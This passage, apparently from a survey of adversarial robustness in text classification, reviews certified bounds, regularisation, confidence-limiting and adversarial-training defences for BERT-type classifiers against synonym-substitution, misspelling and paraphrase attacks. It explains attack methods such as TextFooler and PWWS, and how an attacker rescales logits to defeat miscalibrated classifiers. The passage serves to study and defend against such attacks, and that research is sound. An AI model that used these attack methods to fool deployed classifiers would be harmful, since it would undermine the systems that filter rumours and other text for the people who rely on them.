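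None of these modules guarantees robustness. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) obtains a guarantee by calculating limits on the network's output that hold for every allowed combination of synonyms. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ such combinations, too many to check one by one.

The calculation starts with the smallest box that contains the vectors of a word and its synonyms. Suppose that "dull" has the vector (−2, 1), "boring" (−3, 0) and "drab" (−1, 2). The first coordinate then lies between −3 and −1, and the second between 0 and 2. Suppose also that the network has a single layer, which computes

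s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3

and labels the text negative if s is below zero. The three words give scores of −2, −3 and −1, so all three get the right label.

Interval bound propagation uses the range of each coordinate across all the words, rather than scoring each word separately. To find the highest possible score, it takes the upper limit of each coordinate with a positive weight and the lower limit of each coordinate with a negative one, which gives 2(−1) − 0 + 3 = 1. The lowest possible score is −5. Because the interval from −5 to 1 includes positive scores, the method cannot certify the text, even though no synonym changes its label. The score of 1 comes from the corner (−1, 0), which is not the vector of any of the words.

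In a real network, the output interval of each layer becomes the input interval of the next. Training has to keep these intervals narrow, so Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ)L + κU

where L is the ordinary loss, U is the highest loss that the intervals allow, and κ sets the balance between them. By this loss, the method could count as regularisation. It belongs here because the bounds depend so heavily on the network's design. Jia and colleagues even added a layer that transforms the word vectors so that synonyms fit more tightly into boxes. Without that layer in its proper place, certified accuracy on IMDB development data never exceeded 52.2%.

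The main IMDB results cover three small networks. The genetic attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the certificate gives a lower bound.

| Network | Normal training, genetic attack | Interval training, genetic attack | Interval training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (averages word vectors) | 9.6% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional network (reads short word sequences) | 7.9% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
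| LSTM (reads one word at a time) | 6.9% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The two limits are close, so the networks' accuracy against the listed synonyms is known fairly precisely. The defence lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, whereas running the genetic attack on them took over three hours.

### Why the bounds depend on the architecture

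Every operation in the network needs its own rule for computing intervals. Jia and colleagues had to derive new rules for multiplication and for softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions. Each rule can also make the interval wider than the true range, and later layers can amplify the excess. An LSTM repeats its calculation for every word, which may explain its lower certified accuracy.

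The problem is worse in deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bound propagation on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. SAFER's smoothing certificate avoids this difficulty because it uses only the network's predictions.

### S-GBT: limiting slope and curvature

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how quickly a network's output can change with its input. They use a Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), whose entry M_ij is an upper limit on the rate at which output i can change with input coordinate j, anywhere in the permitted range. Training penalises these entries, which makes the network less sensitive to substitutions.

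Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on curvature, the rate at which those rates themselves change. If a substitution moves the input from x to x + δ, their guarantee for output F_i is

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ M_ij|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk|δ_j||δ_k|

where T_ijk limits the curvature for each pair of input coordinates. The training loss includes penalties on both M and T.

The second sum in the formula can only loosen the guarantee, although Bouri and colleagues describe the result as tighter. M limits the slope at every point, so the first sum is already a valid bound. With one input, M = 2, T = 4 and δ = 0.5, the first sum allows a change of 1.0 and the full formula allows 1.5. The second sum, which accounts for curvature, would help if the first used the actual slope at x. With a slope of 0.5, the bound would then be 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Any advantage of S-GBT as published must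 therefore come from training smoother networks.

The reported "certified robust accuracy", for example 90.7% on Yahoo Answers, is accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches for damaging combinations of substitutions, so it is not certified either. Because it was measured on 1,000 texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly, it must be multiplied by clean accuracy to give an estimate for all texts.

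| Network and dataset | GBM: clean | GBM: under PSO, as reported | S-GBT: clean | S-GBT: under PSO, as reported | S-GBT: estimated share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo Answers | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| LSTM, Yahoo Answers | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 60% |

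The comparison with GBM is fair only if the figures for both methods exclude texts misclassified before the attack. Bouri and colleagues define the measure that way, but some of their baseline figures appear to be percentages of all texts. For interval bound propagation on IMDB, they report 76.0% under the genetic attack and a clean accuracy of 81.7%. These are almost the same as Jia and colleagues' 75.0% and 81%, which are percentages of all texts. If the GBM figures are also percentages of all texts, S-GBT performs worse than GBM in all four rows.

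### What each method needs to know

| Method | Knowledge of the network | Knowledge of synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Textual manifold defence | The vector passed to the classifier | None |
| DiffuseDef | The hidden state before the classifier | None for the added layer |
| PURE | Token vectors, and access to fine-tune the network | None |
| Interval bound propagation | Every operation, with a bounding rule for each | Every word's synonym set, in training and for certificates |
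| S-GBT | Formulas for slope and curvature limits | Only the range of word vectors in training; synonym sets for certificates |

Bouri and colleagues derive their formulas only for LSTMs and convolutional networks. The method can fail even on common convolutional networks that use ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines, because the curvature is then zero almost everywhere and the new penalty has nothing to reduce. The certificates from both bounding methods cover only the synonyms on the defender's list and texts of unchanged length. The three inserted modules have no such formal limits, but they give no guarantee for any particular text. All five methods need access to the network's internal values, so developers cannot use them on a classifier rented through an interface that returns only labels.

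## Regularisation: changing what the training loss rewards

Regularisation keeps the network's design and adds a penalty, βR, to the training loss. Of the three regularisation baselines that Chai and colleagues tested, FTML applies the penalty to the word vectors, OutReg to the predicted probabilities, and FIM to how quickly those probabilities change with the input. Other methods limit the network's confidence, and some of these can make a classifier look much more robust than it is.

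### Word vectors: FTML

Yang and colleagues argue that synonym attacks work because a network can give two similar texts very different internal representations. A penalty could compare each text with its synonym-substituted versions directly, but the number of versions grows exponentially with the length of the text. FTML (Fast Triplet Metric Learning) compares single words instead. For each word w in a training text, it uses a synonym set S(w) of up to eight words and a set N of eight words drawn at random from the dictionary. The penalty is

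R(w) = mean of d(w, s) over S(w) − mean of min(d(w, u), α) over N + α

where d is the straight-line distance between two word vectors, s is a synonym, u is a random word, and α is a cap called the margin.

In a simplified example with invented distances, "dull" is 3 units from its synonym "boring" and 5 from its synonym "drab", while the random words "ticket" and "river" are 4 and 9 units away. With a margin of 6, the distance to "river" is capped at 6. The average distance is then 4 for the synonyms and 5 for the random words, so the penalty is 4 − 5 + 6 = 5. If training moves both synonyms to a distance of 1 and "ticket" to a distance of 7, the penalty falls to 1 − 6 + 6 = 1. Moving "river" further away would not change the penalty. Without the cap, training could keep lowering the penalty by spreading out all the vectors, including those of synonyms.

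FTML averages the penalty over the words of each text and adds it to the ordinary loss with weight β = 1. On IMDB, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 0.6% to 81.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.1%. Under the same attack, interval bound propagation reached 75.9%, with a clean accuracy of 81.7%, and the synonym encoder SEM reached 62.2%.

The attacker in these tests chose substitutes from the same synonym sets that FTML had used in training. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, point out that many defences assume the defender knows the attacker's candidate substitutes, and call this assumption "often unrealistic". Yang and He were two of FTML's three developers.

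This kind of penalty can also strengthen the certificates from interval bound propagation. In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues use another triplet loss to bring synonyms closer together, and prove that this tightens the bounds.

### Outputs: OutReg

Synonyms can have different vectors without doing any harm if the network still gives the same answer. OutReg therefore compares the label probabilities for a clean text with those for its adversarial version. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q departs from another set p:

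KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The sum runs over all labels c. Suppose the classifier's probabilities for a clean review are 0.9 for negative and 0.1 for positive, and an attack changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged, and about 0.01 if it only changes them to 0.85 and 0.15.

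OutReg comes from the ASCC paper, *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021). Apart from a term used only to construct the altered inputs, its training loss is

−log p(y | x) + β KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′))

The first part of the loss rewards the correct label on the clean text x. The second penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for x and for an altered version, x′. Dong and colleagues build x′ by mixing the word vectors of synonyms, so x′ may not correspond to any real sentence.

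The KL term does not use the correct label, so if the network misclassifies the clean text, the term rewards it for misclassifying the altered version in the same way. Only the first part of the loss trains the network to predict the correct label.

### Sensitivity: FIM

Finding a damaging x′ for every training text takes time. FIM avoids this search by estimating how much damage a small change could do. It comes from *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke, 2023), a paper outside text classification. Amortised Bayesian inference trains a network on simulated data to estimate which settings of a scientific model could have produced an observation. In one of the paper's examples, a model of a nerve cell, a barely visible change to a voltage recording gave very different estimates.

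Gloeckler and colleagues start from the same KL divergence. For a small change δ to the input, it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ

where I is the Fisher information matrix (FIM), a table that records how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction. The network is most fragile along the matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction with the strongest response. Calculating that response for every training input is expensive, so they penalise the trace of the matrix, which is the sum of the responses along all its eigenvectors and can never be smaller than the largest one. For a classifier, the trace is

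R = Σ p_c ‖∇ log p_c‖²

or the average squared gradient of the log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves. No attacked input or synonym appears in the formula.

The approximation works for small changes, but replacing a word swaps its vector for another word's, which can be far away. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the average distance between two word vectors was 8.54 before training. A network can be insensitive to tiny changes in the vector for "dull" and still classify the text differently when "drab" replaces it.

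When the penalty is applied to a classifier, training can also reduce R in an unintended way, by making the network's predictions extremely confident instead of making it respond less to its input. For example, a network with one input x might assign a label the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). Its penalty is then 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at x = 0, where p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 at x = 3, where p is 0.998.

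Gloeckler and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy on clean inputs because the penalty changes what the network learns, even with unlimited training data. Chai and colleagues describe a similar problem for regularisation in general, where a large β lowers clean accuracy and a small one gives little protection.

### Information: InfoBERT

*InfoBERT* (2020) adds two loss terms based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let X_i be the input vector for word i, T_i the network's internal feature for that word, and Z the network's representation of the whole text.

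The first term lowers the mutual information between X_i and T_i. If T_i keeps less detail about the exact word, swapping "dull" for "drab" changes it less. Too much compression would also remove information needed for the task, so a weight balances compression against how well the features predict the label. The second term raises the mutual information between Z and selected word features, called anchored features. Two thresholds determine which words qualify.

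### The three baselines under four attacks

Chai and colleagues applied FTML, OutReg and FIM to a BERT rumour detector. The table gives attack success rates on PHEME, so lower figures are better for the defender.

| Defence | DeepWordBug (characters) | TFAdjusted (words) | TREPAT (paraphrase) | ExplainDrive (several levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| FTML | 44% | 44% | 47% | 65% |
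| OutReg | 45% | 42% | 38% | 57% |
| FIM | 57% | 59% | 52% | 73% |

FTML helped against word substitution but not against paraphrase, as one would expect from a penalty based on synonym lists. It helped just as much against DeepWordBug, which is harder to explain because those lists do not contain misspellings. Even against TFAdjusted, 44% of attacks succeeded. In Yang and colleagues' IMDB test, where the attacker and defender used the same synonym list, about 8% succeeded, judging by the accuracy figures. That test also used a different network and different texts.

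Of the three, only OutReg lowered all four rates. FIM made almost no difference to three attacks and made TREPAT more successful, which fits the concern that changing a word is too large a step for FIM's approximation.

### Limiting confidence

An ordinary classification loss rewards extra confidence even after the network labels a training text correctly. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, still lowers the loss. Several defences remove this incentive. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences that need no synonym list, compares four types.

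Flooding-X keeps the training loss near a chosen value b, called the flood level. The underlying technique, flooding, replaces the loss L with

|L − b| + b

If b is 0.10 and the loss falls to 0.04, the new value is 0.16, so the next training step pushes the original loss back up.

Standard label smoothing changes the target probabilities. The usual target for a negative review is 1 for negative and 0 for positive. Smoothing moves a little of this probability to the other label, giving, for example, 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is then lowest when the network predicts 0.9 for negative, which it does when the two logits differ by log 9, or about 2.2. With a target of 1, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. Adversarial label smoothing is a variant of this technique.

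The last type is temperature scaling, which divides every logit l_c by a number T, the temperature, before computing the probabilities:

p_c = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes the largest probability towards 1. Neither changes which label has the highest probability. Training-time temperature scaling uses a high temperature only during training.

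Under TextFooler attacks on SST-2, an undefended BERT was 6.6% accurate. Flooding-X raised this to 11.6%, standard label smoothing to 12.3% and adversarial label smoothing to 15.5%. Flooding-X lowered accuracy under attack for RoBERTa and for DeBERTa, a later network of the same type. Wang and Lin suggest that it stops the network from learning fine distinctions because it treats every training example alike. Temperature scaling did far better than the other methods in their benchmark, but its figures need careful interpretation.

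### The illusion of robustness

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Raina, Tan and colleagues found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that badly miscalibrated classifiers can seem robust because an attacker can learn almost nothing useful from their scores, much as when a random-noise defence uses majority voting.

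The next table uses TextFooler's attack on the review "The plot is dull and the acting wooden" to show what happens if the developer divides the logits by 0.02.

| Version | Difference between logits | Probability of negative, T = 1 | Probability of negative, T = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 0.97 | 1.0000000 |
| "dreary" for "dull" | 1.99 | 0.88 | 1.0000000 |
| "drab" for "dull" | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.0000000 |
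| "drab" for "dull" and "stiff" for "wooden" | −0.16 | 0.46 | 0.0003 |

The last version fools the classifier at either temperature. At T = 0.02, however, the first three scores are the same to seven decimal places, so they provide no basis for choosing "drab", and the attack may never reach the last version.

Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of a trained DeBERTa classifier on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review sentences. This didn't change the classifier's label for any text, but accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

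They then removed the effect. An attacker uses a set of labelled texts to find the temperature at which the classifier's probabilities best fit the correct labels. The attacker rescales the logits by that temperature, runs TextFooler on the rescaled scores, and submits the resulting texts to the original classifier. Accuracy under this attack returned to 17.8%.

Developers can also create this illusion by accident. DDi-AT, an adversarial-training method borrowed from image classification, normalises gradients during training. Raina and colleagues traced the trained model's extreme confidence to this step, which had a similar effect with ordinary training and with PGD, another form of adversarial training.

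| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes | Average confidence on clean texts | Under TextFooler, original scores | Under TextFooler, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 17.8% | – |
| Same network, temperature lowered | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

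Extremely low confidence can also hide useful differences. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature until the classifier gave its chosen label a probability just over 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary calibration hardly changed this figure, but a slower, direct search for the temperature at which the attack worked best reduced it to 22.0%.

Higher accuracy under TextFooler or a similar attack is therefore weak evidence for any defence that alters the classifier's confidence, unless the evaluation also rescales its scores. Raina and colleagues recommend calibration as a minimum check, since it needs only predictions on clean texts. They also suggest examining the textual manifold defence for the same problem. Attacks that use only labels are another check, because rescaling cannot change the predicted label.

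### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues address this by raising the temperature T during training. At T = 10, the logits of a two-label network must differ by about 22 to give a predicted probability of 0.9, compared with 2.2 at T = 1. Training therefore pushes the logits further apart, and Raina and colleagues expect this to make the predicted label harder to change.

Larger differences between logits cannot alone explain an improvement, because multiplying every logit by ten leaves all labels unchanged and calibration would undo it. Any lasting benefit must come from a change in how the network ranks labels for different texts. Raina and colleagues suggest that high temperatures help networks generalise, as they do in image classification, but leave a full explanation to future work.

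They trained DeBERTa at T = 200 and calibrated the scores before every attack. They also normalised gradients, which helped to preserve clean accuracy.

| Training method | Clean, T = 1 | Clean, T = 200 | TextFooler, T = 1 | TextFooler, T = 200 | DeepWordBug, T = 1 | DeepWordBug, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 87.6% | 18.8% | 26.8% | 21.1% | 35.2% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 88.0% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 24.5% | 31.5% |
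| ASCC | 87.8% | 86.4% | 15.1% | 27.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| DeepWordBug texts added | 87.1% | 87.1% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 37.4% | 36.4% |

With ordinary training, the gain was 8 points under TextFooler and 14 under DeepWordBug, with a loss of one point on clean texts. The only decline under attack was in the network already trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings. These gains remain after rescaling, but TextFooler still fools the classifier on most texts.

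Wang and Lin report much larger gains. They call the method TTSO (training-time temperature scaling optimisation) and use T = 10. For BERT on SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 41.6%. Their variant, TTSO++, reached 43.3% by adjusting the temperature for each text:

T = T_base + αH(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the network is least certain. At one point, Wang and Lin say that uncertain predictions call for a lower temperature, but their formula raises it. With two labels, entropy is at most log 2 (about 0.69), so their settings of T_base = 10 and α = 0.5 keep T between 10 and 10.35. It is hard to see why such a small change would improve robustness, and a gain of under two points could be due to chance.

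The larger problem is calibration. In a network trained at T = 10, a logit difference of 22 gives a probability of 0.9 during training. If the network then classifies texts at T = 1, the same difference gives a probability within a billionth of 1, and such extreme confidence can mislead an attack. Raina and colleagues calibrated their high-temperature networks for this reason. Wang and Lin attribute TTSO's success to counteracting the illusion of robustness, but their account of the experiments mentions no calibration before the attacks, so some of the 35-point gain may be that illusion. The 8-point gain that Raina and colleagues measured does not show how much, because the two papers use different networks and datasets.

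### What each method needs for training

| Method | Synonym set | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| FTML | Yes | No |
| OutReg | Yes, in Dong and colleagues' version | Yes: attacked texts or misleading mixtures of word vectors |
| FIM | No | No |
| InfoBERT | No | Small changes to word vectors |
| Flooding-X | No | No |
| Standard and adversarial label smoothing | No | No |
| TTSO and TTSO++ | No | No |

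FIM, Flooding-X, both kinds of label smoothing and both versions of temperature scaling can work with ordinary labelled texts alone. Chai and colleagues nevertheless leave FIM off their list of baselines that train without adversarial texts.

Methods that need no altered inputs also add little training time. In Wang and Lin's timings on three datasets, Flooding-X, label smoothing and temperature scaling took at most 1.3 times as long as ordinary training, while PGD took 4 to 10 times as long. Developers may still want some attacked texts to choose settings. Raina and colleagues found that accuracy under different attacks peaked at similar training temperatures, so a developer could use one attack to choose the temperature and expect it to suit others.

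## Adversarial training: on attacked texts and on word vectors

OutReg uses attacked texts only to compare the classifier's outputs. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give altered inputs the correct label. Researchers usually write its goal as a min–max objective:

min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker may use, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step searches for the version of each text with the highest loss, as an attacker would. The outer step adjusts the parameters to minimise that loss.

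For images, the inner step is fairly easy. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the result is still an image. In text, the gradient may show that moving the vector for "dull" in some direction would raise the loss, but the new vector may not match any word. The alternative is to search through actual words, but even ten words with five synonyms each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions.

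A greedy attack avoids most of that search but is still slow. At TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million classifications, and the worst versions of the reviews change whenever the network's parameters change. Practical methods therefore approximate the inner step by running an existing attack once, moving word vectors along the gradient, or mixing the vectors of synonyms.

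### Adding attacked texts to the training set

The baseline that Chai and colleagues call AT works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Attack its training texts and keep the versions that fool it.
3. Add these to the training set with their correct labels, and train again.

In the film-review example, "The plot is drab and the acting stiff" would enter the training set with the label "negative". Papers on text often call this procedure adversarial data augmentation.

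Adversarial training can use texts from any kind of attack, including paraphrase. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, used it to harden five classifiers of Bangla-language sentiment against attacks that included paraphrasing, translation into English and back, and word substitution. Training on texts from all the attacks together lowered the success rate of each one, but this does not show protection against attacks that were not used in training.

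The procedure's main weakness is that it solves the inner step for a network that the developer then replaces. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed how much this matters in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They attacked a BERT classifier with TextFooler and saved the adversarial texts. They then trained BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the training texts.

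| BERT classifier | SST-2: saved texts | SST-2: new attack | IMDB: saved texts | IMDB: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Retrained with another seed | 45.4% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |

The second classifier had no defence, yet it correctly labelled most of the saved adversarial IMDB texts. A new attack on it succeeded almost every time. Adversarial texts are therefore closely fitted to the network they were made to fool, so a test on saved texts can make any retrained classifier look robust. Si and colleagues also found that augmented classifiers did well on saved texts but poorly against new attacks.

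Results against new attacks depend on the task. In Si and colleagues' tests, augmentation raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 25.5% to 44.6%, but BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose only from 1.6% to 3.1%. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, BERT also gained more on AG News (almost 20 points) than on IMDB (9 points). This may be because IMDB reviews are longer than news items and allow many more combinations of substitutions, so a few attacked versions cover a smaller share of them.

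### Mixing clean and attacked texts

Si and colleagues tried to cover more of the possible attacks by creating training examples between the existing ones. Their method, which they call AMDA and Li and colleagues call MixADA, first adds attacked texts to the training set. It then draws random pairs from the enlarged set and blends them:

x̂ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ŷ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Words cannot be averaged, so x_i and x_j are internal representations of the two texts from one of BERT's upper layers. The labels are blended with the same weight and become probabilities. If λ is 0.7, blending a negative review with an attacked version of a positive one gives a target of 0.7 for negative and 0.3 for positive. The training loss has one part for the real texts and another for the blends.

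One version of the method blends the vectors of all the tokens, and another blends only the vector that BERT uses to represent the whole text. The next table gives BERT's accuracy with the second version.

| Training | SST-2: PWWS | SST-2: TextFooler | IMDB: PWWS | IMDB: TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.8% | 3.0% | 24.2% | 1.6% |
| Attacked texts added | 27.2% | 9.0% | 25.8% | 3.1% |
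| Blending of clean texts only | 22.5% | 4.6% | 32.0% | 2.7% |
| Attacked texts and blending | 31.5% | 17.4% | 60.9% | 17.4% |

The combination did better than either part alone, and clean accuracy fell by at most about one point. For RoBERTa on IMDB, blending all the token vectors raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.4% to 51.8%.

These attacks could change many more words than those in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which could change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review. PWWS replaced an average of 60% of the words when it attacked the RoBERTa classifier trained with token-level blending, and 37% when it attacked the undefended one. A review with 60% of its words replaced may no longer express the same opinion. Blending made no difference in the benchmark, where accuracy under TextFooler was 19.0% with both MixADA and plain augmentation.

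MRAT, one of the baselines that Chai and colleagues tested, pairs each clean text with its attacked version and blends the two. Both have the same label, so the blend should have that label too. MRAT also aligns the label probabilities of the examples it blends. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) notes that when the blending weight λ is 0, the network trains only on attacked texts, and when λ is 1, only on clean ones. Values in between mix the two, but the attacked texts still come from one particular attack.

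On PHEME, MRAT did not clearly improve on AT. The TFAdjusted attack succeeded on 58% of texts when BERT was undefended, 49% with AT and 53% with MRAT.

### SemRoDe: aligning groups of texts

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, plotted BERT's final representations of film reviews and found that attacked texts formed separate clusters from clean texts. The layer that assigns labels had learned from the clean clusters and did badly on the others. SemRoDe trains the network to bring the two groups together.

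It begins by using an existing attack to alter 10% of the training texts. The training loss is

L_base + λ L_dist

where L_base is the ordinary loss on clean texts, L_dist measures how far apart the clean and attacked groups are, and λ sets its weight. OutReg compares each text with its own altered version, but SemRoDe compares whole groups. Its preferred measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of the groups after a mathematical transformation. In a simplified case with one feature and no transformation, the clean texts might average 0.2 and the attacked ones 0.8. Training would then reduce the difference of 0.6.

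The table shows accuracy for BERT on MR, a collection of film-review sentences. SemRoDe and the augmented classifier both learned from TextFooler's texts.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Attacked texts added | 85.6% | 11.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 4.0% |
| SemRoDe | 85.8% | 39.0% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 28.6% |

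Augmentation did not help here, even against the attack that produced its training texts. SemRoDe improved accuracy under all four attacks, including the three not used in training. With RoBERTa, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.0% to 54.8%.

BERT's accuracy under TextFooler depended heavily on the choice of measure. It was 39.0% with MMD, 28.6% with optimal transport (how far one group must be moved to match the other) and 21.0% with CORAL, which compares how features vary together. With straight-line distance it was 8.0%, lower than with ordinary training.

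SemRoDe's loss ignores the labels of the attacked texts, which Formento and colleagues acknowledge could limit the method. If attacked negative reviews moved onto the clean positive ones and vice versa, the group averages could match perfectly while the classifier got every attacked text wrong. The results show that this did not happen on a large scale, but the loss does not prevent it. SemRoDe also generates its attacked texts only once, as AT does, so they become less relevant as the network changes.

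### PGD: moving word vectors step by step

The second approach gives up on producing readable text. If X is the table of word vectors for a text, it adds a table of small changes, δ, chosen to raise the loss:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

The size of δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the largest size allowed. The search can now use the gradient, because the vectors may take any value.

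Projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image classification, repeats one update:

δ_{t+1} = Π( δ_t + α g_t / ‖g_t‖ )

The gradient g_t points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Dividing it by its length and multiplying by α gives a step of length α. If δ is then larger than ε, the projection Π shrinks it to size ε.

Suppose a text has one word, its vector has two numbers, α = 0.10 and ε = 0.15. The search usually starts from a small random change, but here it starts from (0, 0). If the first gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the first step gives δ = (0.06, 0.08). If the next gradient is (4, 3), the second step adds (0.08, 0.06), which brings δ to (0.14, 0.14). The length of δ is now about 0.20, which exceeds ε, so the projection shrinks δ to about (0.106, 0.106). After the last step, the network trains on X + δ with the correct label.

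Each PGD step takes a full forward and backward pass through the network, so K steps take K passes to find δ, plus one to update the parameters. Ordinary training takes only one pass per update.

### FreeLB: using every step for training

PGD uses its intermediate gradients only to find the next δ. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, point out that the same backward pass can also compute the gradient for the network's parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB (short for "free large-batch") uses both:

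1. Start with a small random δ₀.
2. Run the network on X + δ₀, and compute the gradients for δ and for the parameters.
3. Save the parameter gradient, and use the other one to move δ as in PGD.
4. Repeat until there are K saved gradients, then update the parameters once with their average.

With K = 2, PGD would search through δ₀ and δ₁ and train on δ₂, while FreeLB trains only on δ₀ and δ₁. FreeLB therefore learns from mild and strong changes together, as if each text had K altered copies.

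An earlier method, FreeAT, also reuses gradients but updates the parameters after every step, so each new δ comes from a gradient computed before the network changed. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes a similar problem. If different parts are off at each step, each step computes δ for a different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same parts switched off throughout the K steps.

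FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to resist attacks. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, whereas adversarial training in image classification can reduce accuracy on unaltered images by 10 to 15 points.

TAVAT, which Li and Qiu proposed in 2020, refines the search by treating each token separately. It stores earlier changes to each token in the vocabulary as starting points and limits the size of the change for each token. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 31.0%, almost the same as FreeLB's 31.6%.

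### FreeLB++: the effect of the norm limit

Li and colleagues suspected that methods of this kind protected poorly because the limit ε was too small. Developers interested in clean accuracy often set it to about 0.01. The next table shows BERT's accuracy at larger values of ε. Li and colleagues do not name the dataset, but the clean accuracy of about 95% matches their results for AG News.

| Norm limit ε | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
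|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Loosening the limit from 0.01 to 1 raised accuracy under TextFooler by 15 points for FreeLB and 23 for PGD, but FreeLB's accuracy under BERT-Attack fell slightly. Clean accuracy changed by at most about half a point.

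The last two rows are identical because δ never exceeded the limit ε = 1. Each step has length α, so after t steps δ can be no larger than about tα. If that is below ε, the projection has no effect, and the number of steps determines how far the search can go. FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the projection. With more steps, it reached 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, and its clean accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 94.5% for ordinary BERT.

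Li and colleagues regard adversarial training as an exploration of the space around each text. A short search covers only a small region, so an attack that moves the text further produces input the network has never trained on. If the search goes too far, the altered vectors no longer resemble those of the original text, and learning to label them interferes with learning the task.

Their results fit this explanation. Clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps. Accuracy under attack was highest with 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB++, and declined with more steps. FreeLB++ probably tolerates more steps because its average still includes the early, mild changes, while PGD trains only on the last and most extreme one.

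### FAT: one step from a remembered start

Multi-step training is slow. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) reports that PGD takes about two hours for one pass through the 25,000 IMDB training reviews with BERT on a single graphics card. The paper's own method, FAT, is the fast baseline that Chai and colleagues cite from a 2025 paper. FAT is based on two measurements with 1,000 IMDB reviews.

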